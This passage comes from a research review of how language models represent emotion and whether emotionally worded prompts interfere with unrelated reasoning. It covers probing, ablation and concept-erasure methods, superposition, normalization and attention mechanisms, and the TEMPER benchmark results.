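Arousal is much less stable than valence. Its correlation in Gemma was only 0.18 in the words' starting vectors, and it changed sign from layer to layer before settling at layer 27. When Hollowell recomputed the axes from only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second axis. Although the correlation of 0.67 is almost identical to Claude's, Hollowell therefore doesn't count the arousal result as replicated.

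With a shorter list of emotions, Reichman and colleagues interpreted the second axis as dominance, the third as approach or avoidance, and only the fourth as arousal. These labels are loose, because happiness and surprise sit opposite fear on both the first axis (valence) and the second (dominance), so the two labels depend on where a few other emotions fall.

Psychologists have drawn the valence–arousal plane in two ways, and language-model researchers have reported both. In Russell's 1980 circumplex, emotions form a circle. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a circle of 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models. They had each model rate the emotion words for valence and arousal, then found the two directions that best reproduced the ratings. In Llama, the correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

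The researchers fitted the directions to the ratings, so the layout probably gets much of its shape from the ratings. If the ratings form a rough circle, the vectors will too. The circle is also loose. The standard deviation of the emotions' distances from its centre is 25 to 36% of the average distance. Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 44,728 English words with human ratings. At the best layers, the correlation with those ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Isolated words may give little information about arousal, which depends more on the situation.

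Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found a V instead, with neutral texts at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. This shape makes sense if strong emotions of either kind are more arousing than mild ones. Choi and Weber asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments, and kept the comments each model labelled correctly. For every pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from the model's hidden states, and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. The resulting maps matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

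The V-shaped arrangement suggests that the emotion space is not fully linear. Choi and Weber measured the bend by comparing the direct distance between two emotions with the distance along a chain of neighbouring emotions. The chain distance divided by the direct distance ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral, excluding the top and bottom tenths of values. Allowing for the bend gave a clearly better map when they reduced the emotions to one dimension, but made almost no difference with two or more. They call the nonlinearity modest and conclude that linear methods remain a good approximation.

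The distance measure could have produced some of this bend. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so two emotions that are far apart get nearly the same distance as two that are even farther apart, which can turn a straight arrangement into an arch. Choi and Weber got similar results with cosine distances, so that explanation is less likely. A bigger limitation is that they had asked the models to name the emotion, and the models were right only 19% and 14% of the time. The hidden states from those few correct answers may partly reflect the model preparing its answer. The structure could be weaker when a model solves a maths problem, because it doesn't have to name an emotion.

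The distinction between pleasant and unpleasant is also more prominent than finer distinctions between emotions. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) clustered hidden states without using the texts' emotion labels. In all seven models, two clusters gave the cleanest split, although the texts had 28 emotion labels. Linear probes could still recover much of the finer detail. Moving hidden states along an "anger" direction may therefore mostly make them more negative.

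### Neurons and circuits

A direction read from a whole hidden state doesn't show which parts of the model produced it. Reichman and colleagues counted the neurons (individual units) that respond selectively to an emotion. They called a neuron selective if its highest activation on any token in a text separated one emotion from all the others with an AUROC above 0.9. In base Llama, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer were selective for a given one of Ekman's six emotions, ranging from 48% for fear to 98% for sadness. The share was about the same in the first and last layers.

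The 75% share is surprisingly large, and text length could have inflated it. A longer text gives a neuron more chances to reach a high activation. In Zhang and Zhong's corpus, the median sad post had 27 words and the median surprised post had 12. If the rewrites differed in a similar way, many neurons would look selective for sadness just because the sad texts were longer. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that emotion depends on a small, separate set of neurons.

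Wang and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributes to the emotion reading, rather than what it responds to. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The neuron's contribution is its activation times the dot product of that vector with an emotion direction. The researchers ranked the neurons by contribution and switched off the top ones in every layer. Switching off the first two to four neurons per layer lowered the reading sharply, and switching off as many as 128 lowered it only a little more. Attention heads showed the same pattern.

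The way the neurons are chosen almost guarantees that switching them off will lower the reading, so the more interesting result is how few neurons it takes. Emotion-selective neurons could still be common, since thousands of neurons could respond to a sad text while only a few push the residual stream in the "sad" direction.

Wang and colleagues then combined the most important neurons and heads across layers into what they call emotion circuits. Amplifying a circuit made the model express the intended emotion in 99.65% of test cases without any instruction to do so, compared with 91.22% for steering with emotion vectors. The researchers found these circuits in a model instructed to write emotionally, so they are circuits for expressing emotion and may not activate when a model reads an angrily worded arithmetic problem.

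### From one token to the next

If a word problem starts with an insult, the emotional information can affect the calculation only if it reaches the tokens where the model handles the numbers, or the later ones where it works out the answer. The 2023 work on sentiment showed that sentiment can spread to other tokens. According to Hollowell, models gather it at tokens with no emotional content of their own, such as punctuation and names.

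Sofroniew and colleagues tested how emotional context carries over to later words, using a message from someone married for ten years. In one version things have been "really hard" lately, and in the other they have been "really good". Both continue with the same sentence about an anniversary party. At the word "hard" or "good", Claude's early layers showed the largest difference in the "happy" reading. Over the shared sentence, the early layers barely differed between versions, but the late layers maintained a difference, which was largest at "throwing" and then continued at a low level. The wording of that sentence can't explain the late-layer difference because it is the same in both versions.

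Other examples fit the same division between early and late layers. When a user wrote that they did not feel an emotion, the early layers still responded to the emotion word, but the reading fell to near zero in the late layers. Another message, in which a user felt great after taking Tylenol, gave the dose as either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The early layers showed no clear difference at the number, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. The readings seem to reflect the tone of individual words in early layers and their combined meaning in later ones.

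Even in late layers, the vectors mostly track the emotion that is relevant at that point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions and each is mentioned again later. At each later mention, the reading for that person's emotion rose and the reading for the other person's stayed low. The readings also change when the speaker changes. Readings during Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon just before it, but at only 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. The researchers also trained a probe to find a direction that represents a speaker's emotion at every token, but it failed to generalize to ordinary documents.

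Zhang and Zhong seem to have found the lasting emotion signal that Sofroniew and colleagues did not. They had two models write replies of up to 512 tokens to emotional posts, then trained a probe to identify the emotion of the original post from a hidden state in the reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens, with anger and fear lasting longest and joy and surprise fading much sooner.

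However, the model's reply can reveal the user's emotion. With no special instructions, only 18% of Qwen3 4B's replies to angry posts sounded angry, according to the larger model that classified them. But a patient, soothing reply is also a good clue that the user was angry. A probe could pick up that tone at each token even if the model had stored nothing about the user. A fairer test would put the same reply after different posts, as the anniversary messages put the same sentence after different words.

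The two findings are therefore compatible. Information about a user's anger can remain recoverable for a long time without the "angry" vector staying active. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model may represent it nonlinearly or store it at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed.

The anniversary example gives some support to the idea of interference, but the couple's mood is still relevant to how Claude should answer a question about their party. In an angrily worded problem about train times, the anger stops being relevant once the numbers begin, and the readings might drop there. Interference could still occur even if they did, because attention can retrieve information about the insult at any later token, including while the model writes out its working.

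## Whether the model uses the emotional information it encodes

The second premise in the argument for interference is that the model's later computation uses the emotional information in its hidden states. Researchers test this by removing the information while the model runs, then checking whether its answers get worse.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this test and applied it to BERT, an older Google language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. A linear probe on BERT's last hidden states identified a word's part of speech, out of 12, with 92% accuracy, and predicted with 85% accuracy whether the word started a phrase. They then removed the information about each property in turn and had BERT identify words that were visible in its input. Removing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to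 62%, while removing the information about phrase starts didn't lower it. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the removal lowered BERT's accuracy.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, though Elazar and colleagues suggest that it does so only in earlier layers. A null result therefore applies only to the computation after the point of removal.

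A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because almost any damage to the hidden states makes a model worse. In one control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. In another, they gave BERT's output layer the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained that layer. Accuracy then recovered fully, so the missing property could account for the loss.

### Removing a direction or a concept

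Ablation usually takes the form of a projection. If v is a direction of length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · v)v

We can extend the earlier two-number example to four numbers, with h = (2, 1, 4, 2) and the anger direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The anger reading is still 2, so the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 4, 2), which has a reading of 0. To remove a subspace, we do the same for each of several perpendicular directions that span it.

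Removing one direction often leaves some of the concept behind, because several directions can each carry part of it. A newly trained classifier can often still recover the concept, as Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, removes the directions it relied on, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues used this method on BERT.

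Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what linear concept erasure requires. They proved that hidden states are useless to every linear classifier if and only if all the classes have the same mean. Part of this is easy to see. A linear classifier's average score for angry texts equals its score for the average angry text, so if angry and calm texts have the same average, no choice of weights can give them different average scores. LEACE makes the class means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

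h′ = h − P(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the hidden states, and the matrix P picks out the part that varies with the concept. The formula acts on a state's deviation from the mean, so it leaves the average state unchanged. Plain projection instead sets every reading to zero, even if ordinary texts have a reading of 10.

The choice of removal method can greatly change the result. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used three methods to remove information about 45 fine-grained parts of speech from BERT's hidden states. One was mean projection, which removes a difference-of-means direction for each class. BERT's accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

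| Removal method | Projections | Accuracy after removing parts of speech | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Each of BERT's hidden states has only 768 numbers, so 765 projections can remove almost everything in it. Random removal on that scale did even more damage than targeted removal, so the first row isn't evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The other two rows are, but the performance drop in them is 23 to 29 points instead of 80.

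Belrose and colleagues saw a similar discrepancy in LLaMA 7B. Erasing parts of speech at every layer raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a cruder method. Erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. In BERT, they found that erasure had the largest effect at layer 11, although parts of speech are easiest to decode in earlier layers. Likewise, removing emotion may not have the largest effect at the layer where it is easiest to decode.

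These methods remove only linear information, so a model that also stores a concept nonlinearly may still use it after a perfect linear erasure.

### Emotion directions and the sentiment of tweets

Khan and colleagues applied this kind of test to directions for eight emotions (joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust) in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B. The task was to classify a text as positive or negative. Readings on these directions were enough to classify 88.66% of tweets correctly in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger.

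To test whether the models use this information, the researchers removed the emotion subspace from the text's tokens at one layer. The subspace has seven dimensions because the eight emotion vectors add up to zero. They then determined the model's own answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. On 600 tweets, removing the subspace lowered accuracy by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger. Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points.

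This comparison is unfair because removing the emotion subspace changes the hidden state much more than removing a random subspace does. Khan and colleagues measured the size of each change by its energy, which is the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the original state. The energy was 4.66% in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger for the emotion subspace, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for random subspaces. A larger change would probably do more damage, whatever its direction.

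They therefore also ran an energy-matched comparison, in which they removed only a fraction β of the emotional component. For a single direction, the formula becomes

h′ = h − β(h · v)v

The example state (2, 1, 4, 2) has a squared length of 25. Removing its anger component changes it by a vector of length 2, so the energy of the change is 4/25, or 16%. The reading along the random direction u = (0, 0, 0.6, −0.8) is 0.8, so removing that component has an energy of 0.64/25, or 2.6%. Setting β to 0.4 gives the anger removal the same energy, because (0.4 × 2)² = 0.64. The anger reading then falls from 2 to 1.2 instead of to 0.

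Khan and colleagues chose β separately for each text and each of 50 random subspaces. They ran the comparison on tweets and on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Model and texts | No removal | Random removal | Energy-matched emotion removal | Extra loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 87.17% | 86.39% | 84.00% | 2.39 |
| 3B, tweets | 87.50% | 87.04% | 85.94% | 1.10 |
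| 0.5B, SST-2 | 90.00% | 89.81% | 89.15% | 0.66 |
| 3B, SST-2 | 81.67% | 81.70% | 81.14% | 0.57 |

They also repeated all four comparisons with the neutral components removed from the emotion vectors, and got similar results on tweets. Running eight comparisons makes a false positive more likely, so they adjusted the significance tests with the Holm method. After the adjustment, all the effects on tweets were still significant, but none of those on SST-2 were. The larger model's result on tweets is borderline. Its adjusted p-value was 0.042, a stricter confidence interval included zero, and the 1.10-point effect amounts to only about seven tweets out of 600.

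Because energy grows with the square of β, the matched removals took out only about 40% of the emotional component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The small losses therefore don't mean that the models barely use the emotion subspace. The tweet results support a narrower claim, that a given amount of disturbance does more damage inside the emotion subspace than in a random one. A fair test of full removal would need larger random subspaces as controls, with about 42 dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger, to match the energy in the emotion subspaces.

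The damage also may not be specific to emotion. In both models, the emotion subspace contains more than half of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, measured by squared length. Removing the subspace therefore takes away much of the plain distinction between positive and negative. Khan and colleagues say their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

### A much larger effect from a single axis

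In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) reported far larger losses from removing only one direction. Radwan averaged the hidden states of about 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the main axis of variation among the nine averages. Removing this valence axis at every layer and token lowered sentiment accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 points in Llama 3 8B, 15.8 in Qwen3 1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3 8B. Removing random directions, three per model, lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average.

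Much of the difference between Radwan's results and those of Khan and colleagues probably comes from how they measured sentiment. Khan and colleagues used the model's own answers, while Radwan trained a separate classifier on the unaltered model's hidden states and then applied it to the altered ones. Such a classifier can fail even if the altered states still contain all the information needed for the task.

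Suppose positive sentences have valence readings of about 12, negative sentences have readings of about 8, and the classifier puts its cut-off at 10. Removing the axis gives every sentence a reading of 0, so the classifier labels them all negative and is right about half the time. A new classifier might still separate the sentences easily using other directions. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy fell to 50.46%, which is about what this failure would produce. Retraining the classifier after the removal would show how much information was left, and a method like LEACE would avoid shifting the average reading.

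Radwan's steering results give another reason for caution. Adding the valence axis changed the sentiment of generated text in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen models, even though the Qwen models had the largest losses from ablation. If the Qwen models relied heavily on the axis, we would expect adding it to have some effect.

The interventions also differed. Radwan removed the axis at every layer, which stops later layers from restoring it, while Khan and colleagues intervened at only one. Radwan gave the random directions the same length as the valence axis, but this doesn't equalize the disturbance, because the ablation formula uses vectors of length 1. In Llama 3 8B, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of a hidden state's squared length, and the valence axis could easily account for many times more.

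Khan and colleagues' full removal on SST-2 is a closer comparison because it also had no energy matching. It lowered performance by 1.50 points in the smaller model and 4.17 in the larger, not far below the loss in Llama 3 8B. Radwan's experiment is good evidence that a sentiment classifier can depend on the valence axis, but much weaker evidence that the model itself does.

### Naming an emotion

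Sentiment classification only requires distinguishing positive from negative, so it can't show whether a model uses directions for particular emotions. A better test is to have the model name the emotion in a text.

For this task, researchers have tested whether the emotional information is necessary and whether it is sufficient. Removing information tests whether the model needs it. Barez and colleagues contrast this with activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another to test whether those activations are enough to produce the behaviour.

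*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* by Shu, Singh and ElSherief applies both tests to sparse autoencoder features. Seven Gemma and Llama models read people's accounts of their own experiences and chose among six emotions. The researchers selected an average of only 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. To test necessity, they set an emotion's features to zero at one layer and counted how many correct answers changed to a different emotion. In Gemma 2 9B, this changed fewer than 20% of correct answers at the earliest layers with emotion features and around 80% at the final layers. Across models, "fear" answers depended most on the selected features and "disgust" answers least.

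To test sufficiency, the researchers copied feature values from a text with one emotion into the model's run on a text with another. This again succeeded more often in deeper layers, and fear features were again the most effective. Disgust features often changed the answer to "anger" instead of "disgust", which fits the concern that a direction for one unpleasant emotion may partly represent another.

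Early features may matter even though ablating them has a weak effect, since the model may recover the emotion from other features or from earlier tokens. The researchers found that the features form a chain. After removing one layer's features, they restored the next layer's to their original values. This recovered 73 to 105% of the lost score for fear and 51 to 75% for disgust, depending on the model.

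The strong effect of late ablations is also less surprising because the researchers chose features partly by whether switching them off lowered the score for the emotion's name. Near the output, a feature could meet this criterion simply by making the word "fear" more likely. Ablations in the middle layers are therefore better evidence of whether the model uses emotional information to work out its answer.

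In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found strong effects when they patched the last token's activations in ten models, five layers at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching hidden states had no effect in the early layers, but from layer 10 onwards it usually transferred the emotion from one text to the other. Patching only the outputs of attention blocks worked mainly at layers 9 to 11. This suggests that attention gathers emotional information from the text at those layers and adds it to the last token's hidden state, where it remains until the output.

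Patching a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, including any answer the model has already computed, so it is a less specific test than patching a few sparse features. In their earlier ablations of neurons and attention heads, Wang and colleagues measured the fall in the emotion reading rather than a change in the model's text, so those results are even weaker evidence about whether the model uses emotional information.

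The patching and sparse-feature results are good evidence for the second premise on tasks about emotion, but they leave effects on unrelated tasks almost untested. Tak and colleagues ran one control, a different task with similar syntax. The units that mattered for naming emotions weren't critical for the control task, which depended most on the final layers. This suggests that a model can do some other tasks without those units, but not that strong emotion in the prompt would leave those tasks unaffected. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that removing emotion directions after the last layer barely changed a text's tone at normal strength but rewrote 53 to 62% of unrelated answers at triple strength. However, an intervention at that point can affect only the choice of the next word.

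## What interference would be and how it could happen

A model that has to name a character's emotion should use the emotional information in its hidden states. A model that has to add up prices should not. Interference is a change in task computation caused by emotional information that is irrelevant to the correct answer. An experiment has to establish three things to show it:

1. The correct answer is the same whatever the emotion.
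2. The computation that produces the answer changes.
3. The emotional information in the hidden states causes the change.

An emotion can interfere with a task without causing an error. Suppose a model is solving a sum, and it gives the right answer a score of 6 and the best wrong answer a score of 4. If angry wording narrows this lead from 2 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly, but it might now get a harder sum wrong if the lead there was smaller to begin with. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss small amounts of interference. An emotion that widened the lead would also count as interference.

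"Interference" has another meaning in research on how networks store information. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for example, uses it for the overlap between any two directions that are not at right angles. This overlap is one possible cause of interference in the sense used here, but it can exist without affecting any answer.

### Evidence, distraction and damage

Three other effects can look like interference. One is the proper use of emotion as evidence. If a model is ranking complaints by urgency, a customer's fury is relevant and should affect the ranking.

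Another possible cause is ordinary distraction by extra words. A neutral sentence about the weather might do just as much harm as an insult. Dokme and colleagues controlled for this by having a language model pad each problem with bland filler until it was about as long as the emotional versions. They also looked for errors on emotional versions that were no longer than the original, since extra length can't explain those. Neither control fully isolates emotion, because an insult is also more vivid and harder to predict than words like "standard" or "routine".

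The third is general damage from pushing a hidden state too far. As with ablation, researchers need to compare against several random directions of the same size. When Khan and colleagues steered sentiment classification with a valence direction, it had less effect than the most effective random direction. It had more effect only after they removed the components that neutral texts share. Valence is plainly relevant to sentiment classification, so the comparison matters even more on an unrelated task.

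### Three hard cases

Suppose a frightened user has taken 1,000 mg of Tylenol, an ordinary dose, and asks whether that is safe. If the user's fear makes the model call the dose dangerous, that is interference. But fear is weak evidence that the user has symptoms or took more than they said. A model that gives the usual answer and then asks about symptoms is using that evidence properly.

Removing a fear direction would not easily settle this case, because danger can raise the reading even when nobody is afraid, as in Sofroniew and colleagues' cheerful message about 8,000 mg of Tylenol. If the model overlooked that overdose once the direction was removed, that would show that it uses the direction as evidence of danger, not that fear interferes with judging doses.

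The insulting student in *TEMPER* is a simpler case. The student has exam scores of 70 and 45 and a homework average of 90, and needs an overall grade of 70. These three scores and the final exam each count for a quarter of the grade, so the student needs 4 × 70 − (70 + 45 + 90) = 75 on the final, whatever they think of the teacher. If the model answers 75 and adds some sympathy, the anger has changed the reply without affecting the arithmetic. A wrong answer, such as 70, could be due to the anger or just to the extra words.

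Whether sarcasm should affect a model's answer depends on the question. Suppose a passage reads, "The 8:15 turned up at 9:05. Punctual as ever." The train arrived at 9:05 whatever the tone, so the sarcasm would be interfering if it changed the model's answer to "When did it arrive?" "Is this train usually punctual?" is also a factual question, but answering it correctly requires recognizing the sarcasm. Removing all information about tone would therefore prevent the interference but also cause the model to get the second question wrong.

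Even a dataset designed for neutral questions can include some that are about emotion. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) wanted questions like "What vocations did Faust study?", where the misery of the passage is irrelevant. But one of their published examples asks what civilized people find disgusting (raw meat). Disgust is part of that question, so an effect of disgust on the answer would not clearly be interference.

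### Overlap

Emotion would interfere most directly if a later layer picked up some of the emotion direction while reading information about the task. This is plausible because a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and human writing contains far more concepts than that.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

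In superposition, one active feature makes others look slightly active. A network can filter this out if few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. If one feature has a value of 1 and the others are absent, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero recovers the right values. But if two features have a value of 1, each reads only 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and every reading is 0, as if no feature were present.

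An angrily worded sum could be a combination that gets past the filter. Dokme and colleagues suspect that emotional framing is rarer in training data than in real use. If so, training would have put little pressure on a model to separate its representations of anger and quantities. This is speculative, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalizes from their toy models to real networks.

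To see the effect on a task, let r be the direction along which a later layer reads a quantity, t the direction that represents the quantity, and v the emotion direction, all of length 1. Adapting a formula from Shi and colleagues, the layer's reading is

r · h = (r · t) × quantity + (r · v) × emotion + everything else

If r and v have a cosine similarity of 0.1, moving the hidden state by 5 along v adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading. Suppose this raises the score of a wrong answer by the same amount. The model will get the problem wrong if the right answer led by 0.3, but not if it led by 2. If the shift raises the right answer's score equally, the model's answer stays the same.

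Interference depends on how much the emotion vector v overlaps with r, the direction along which a layer reads a quantity. Even if v overlaps with the quantity's own vector t, r can be tilted slightly away from t so that it doesn't overlap with v, just as a probe for "happy" can tilt away from "cat". So an overlap between the vectors for anger and some quantity doesn't show whether anger affects the layer that reads the quantity.

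A cosine of 0.1 is also larger than crowding makes necessary. Shi and colleagues give a bound that implies that, among a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.016, ignoring the sign. Two random directions typically overlap by about the same amount. At 0.016, a push of 5 would add only 0.08 to the reading. Superposition therefore makes small overlaps unavoidable, but a large effect from a single readout would need either an unusually large overlap or a very close decision. Many small overlaps could also add up.

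### Normalization

An emotion direction at right angles to every task readout could still affect the task. Before each attention or feed-forward block reads a hidden state, the model normalizes the state, which roughly means dividing it by its length. Suppose the state has length 10, and emotional wording adds a perpendicular component of 5. The new length is

√(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2

After normalization, every other component is 10 / 11.2 ≈ 0.89 times its previous size. The components that represent the numbers in the problem are therefore about 11% smaller, even though nothing was added along their directions.

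A component of 5 is plausible. It would put the new state at a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 0.11 from the old one. Dokme and colleagues compared final-layer states for emotional and original versions of the same problems in four models, and found average distances from 0.19 for anger to 0.26 for fear and disgust. The average for neutral paraphrases was 0.04. However, emotion directions may account for only part of these distances.

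At the output, the shrinkage mostly affects confidence. If two candidate answers have scores of 4 and 2, the model gives the higher-scoring one 88% of the probability they share. Multiplying both scores by 0.89 lowers this to 86% and leaves their order unchanged. Earlier in the model, the effect can be more abrupt. If a neuron responds only to inputs above 1.8, an input of 2 activates it, but the same input shrunk to 1.79 does not.

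Real models contain a mechanism of this kind. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron that greatly increases the normalization scale while barely changing the ranking of possible next tokens. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found such neurons in five model families. The neurons add a large component to the final hidden state in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. This lengthens the hidden state, so normalization shrinks all the token scores together.

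Stolfo and colleagues checked this explanation by fixing each neuron at its average activation, once with normalization free to adjust and once with its scale held constant. For randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's predictions was about the same both times. For the confidence neurons, much of the effect disappeared when the scale was held constant. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in Gemma 2 2B from removing a direction that a sparse autoencoder had found. The same test would work for an emotion direction, though none of these experiments involved emotion.

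### Attention

Emotional words could also interfere without changing the hidden states of the numbers at all. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share = e^score / the sum of e^score over all tokens

The head then copies information from each token in proportion to its share. Suppose that, at the token where the model works out its answer, the head gives a score of 2 to the number needed for the answer and 0 to each of eight other tokens. The number's share is e² / (e² + 8), or about 48%. If four of the other tokens are insults and their emotional content raises their scores to 1, the number's share falls to about 33%, so the head copies less information from the number and more from the insults.

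Extra words of any kind also reduce the number's share, so this route is easy to confuse with ordinary distraction. If the share again starts at 48%, adding four neutral words with a score of 0 lowers it to 38%. Adding four insults with a score of 1 instead lowers it to 28%. Ten points of that 20-point drop come from having more words. The other ten could be due to emotion, but only if the insults score highly because they are emotional and not for some other reason, such as being rare.

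Reichman and colleagues found that attention patterns vary with the tone of a passage. That variation might not reduce the number's share of attention, so researchers would need to measure attention to the facts required to answer the question.

### What each route predicts

The three routes can occur together. For instance, if normalization shrinks the number's score from 2 to 1.79, its share of attention falls from 48% to 43%. But their predictions differ enough that experiments could distinguish them:

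| | Overlap | Normalization | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers affected | Those with a task readout that overlaps with the emotion direction | Potentially all, since every block normalizes its input | Those where heads gather the facts for the answer |
| Doubling a small dose | Doubles the shift | Roughly quadruples the shrinkage | Roughly doubles the loss of attention |
| Reversing the direction | Reverses the shift | Gives the same shrinkage | Can reverse the loss of attention |
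| Random direction of the same size | Usually a much smaller effect | About the same effect | Usually a much smaller effect |
| Targeted remedy | Remove the emotion direction before the readout | Hold the normalization scale fixed | Restore the original attention shares |

The dose predictions apply to internal quantities, not to accuracy. The model gives a wrong answer only once that answer scores higher than the right one, so under any of the routes, accuracy could stay flat and then fall suddenly as the dose increases. This is another reason to record the scores of the candidate answers.

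A steering experiment with a random control can miss interference that happens through normalization. After normalization, a random perpendicular push of 5 shrinks the other components just as much as an emotional push of 5, so researchers would classify the effect as general damage. But if angry wording in a prompt lengthens hidden states by adding an emotional component, and this disrupts the model's arithmetic, the anger has interfered. To detect this, researchers would have to measure the lengths of hidden states on angry and calm versions of the same problem.

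Steering can also fail to reveal interference through attention. Researchers often add the same vector at every token, which may raise every token's score by about the same amount. In the example, raising all nine scores by 1 leaves the number's share unchanged at 48%. In real models, the added vector also changes the attending token, and scores depend on position, so the increases won't cancel exactly. Still, a weak effect from steering every token would not rule out a stronger effect from insults in only part of a prompt.

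Rewriting the problem in a neutral tone could help whichever of the three routes caused the interference, so a successful rewrite doesn't identify the cause. Removing the emotion direction is more specific, but it also shortens the hidden state, which would undo some of the shrinkage from normalization. Holding the normalization scale fixed during the removal separates that effect from the effect of removing the direction itself.

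The layer at which the direction is removed also matters. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman and colleagues point out that a change confined to the emotion subspace at one layer can spread into other directions at later layers. If the anger direction has already altered a calculation by layer 15, removing it at layer 20 will not undo that change.

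## Whether emotional wording changes answers to the same problem

The most direct test for interference is to give a model the same problem in calm and emotional wording and compare the answers. Dokme and colleagues did this in *TEMPER* with 900 problems, each in six emotional versions. They also compared the hidden states for the two wordings. This partly tests the third premise, that emotional wording moves hidden states along emotion directions during an unrelated task.

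Since rewording alone could also change the answers, much depends on how the researchers produced the emotional versions.

### How TEMPER makes its rewrites

The researchers first had DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, rewrite school maths problems in each of Ekman's six emotions. They used these examples to train five translators, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which can make a neutral problem emotional or an emotional problem neutral. The training minimized

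L = L(text) + λ × L(emotion)

where the first term measures how far the translator's output departs from the example, and the second how far its hidden states depart from an emotion classifier's representation of the target emotion. A larger λ makes the rewrites more intense. One problem is about a company that can make 5,000 chocolate bars a day. With λ at 0.02, the sad version has the company making them in "one lonely day". With λ at 400, the chocolate is gone and only a string of phrases about hearts and sorrow remains. The benchmark uses translators with λ at 0.5 or below.

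Each rewrite then had to pass several checks:

1. A program checked that all the numbers and words such as "each" and "half" were still there, and that the rewrite didn't give away the answer.
2. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the problem was still mathematically the same, and people reviewed every rewrite it flagged.
3. From the versions that passed, the researchers chose the one least similar to the original. They paired it with the same translator's attempt to make it neutral again.

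The second check caught errors that crowd workers had missed. In one sad rewrite, Maddison's five boxes of marbles had become five empty boxes, but the workers had judged the problem unchanged. The researchers found that 0.8 to 1.4% of emotional rewrites altered the mathematics, and they replaced each of these with another translator's version.

The finished benchmark has 5,400 pairs of emotional and neutralized texts. They come from 400 GSM8K problems, 300 easier arithmetic problems from MultiArith, and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge.

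### How much accuracy falls

Dokme and colleagues tested twelve open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and six larger or commercial models, which they call "frontier" models. They also tested each problem padded with bland filler, as a control for length. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, when the prompt simply asked for the answer:

| Problems and models | Original | Emotional | Neutralized | Padded |
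|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, open | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 77.3 |
| GSM8K, frontier | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 96.6 |
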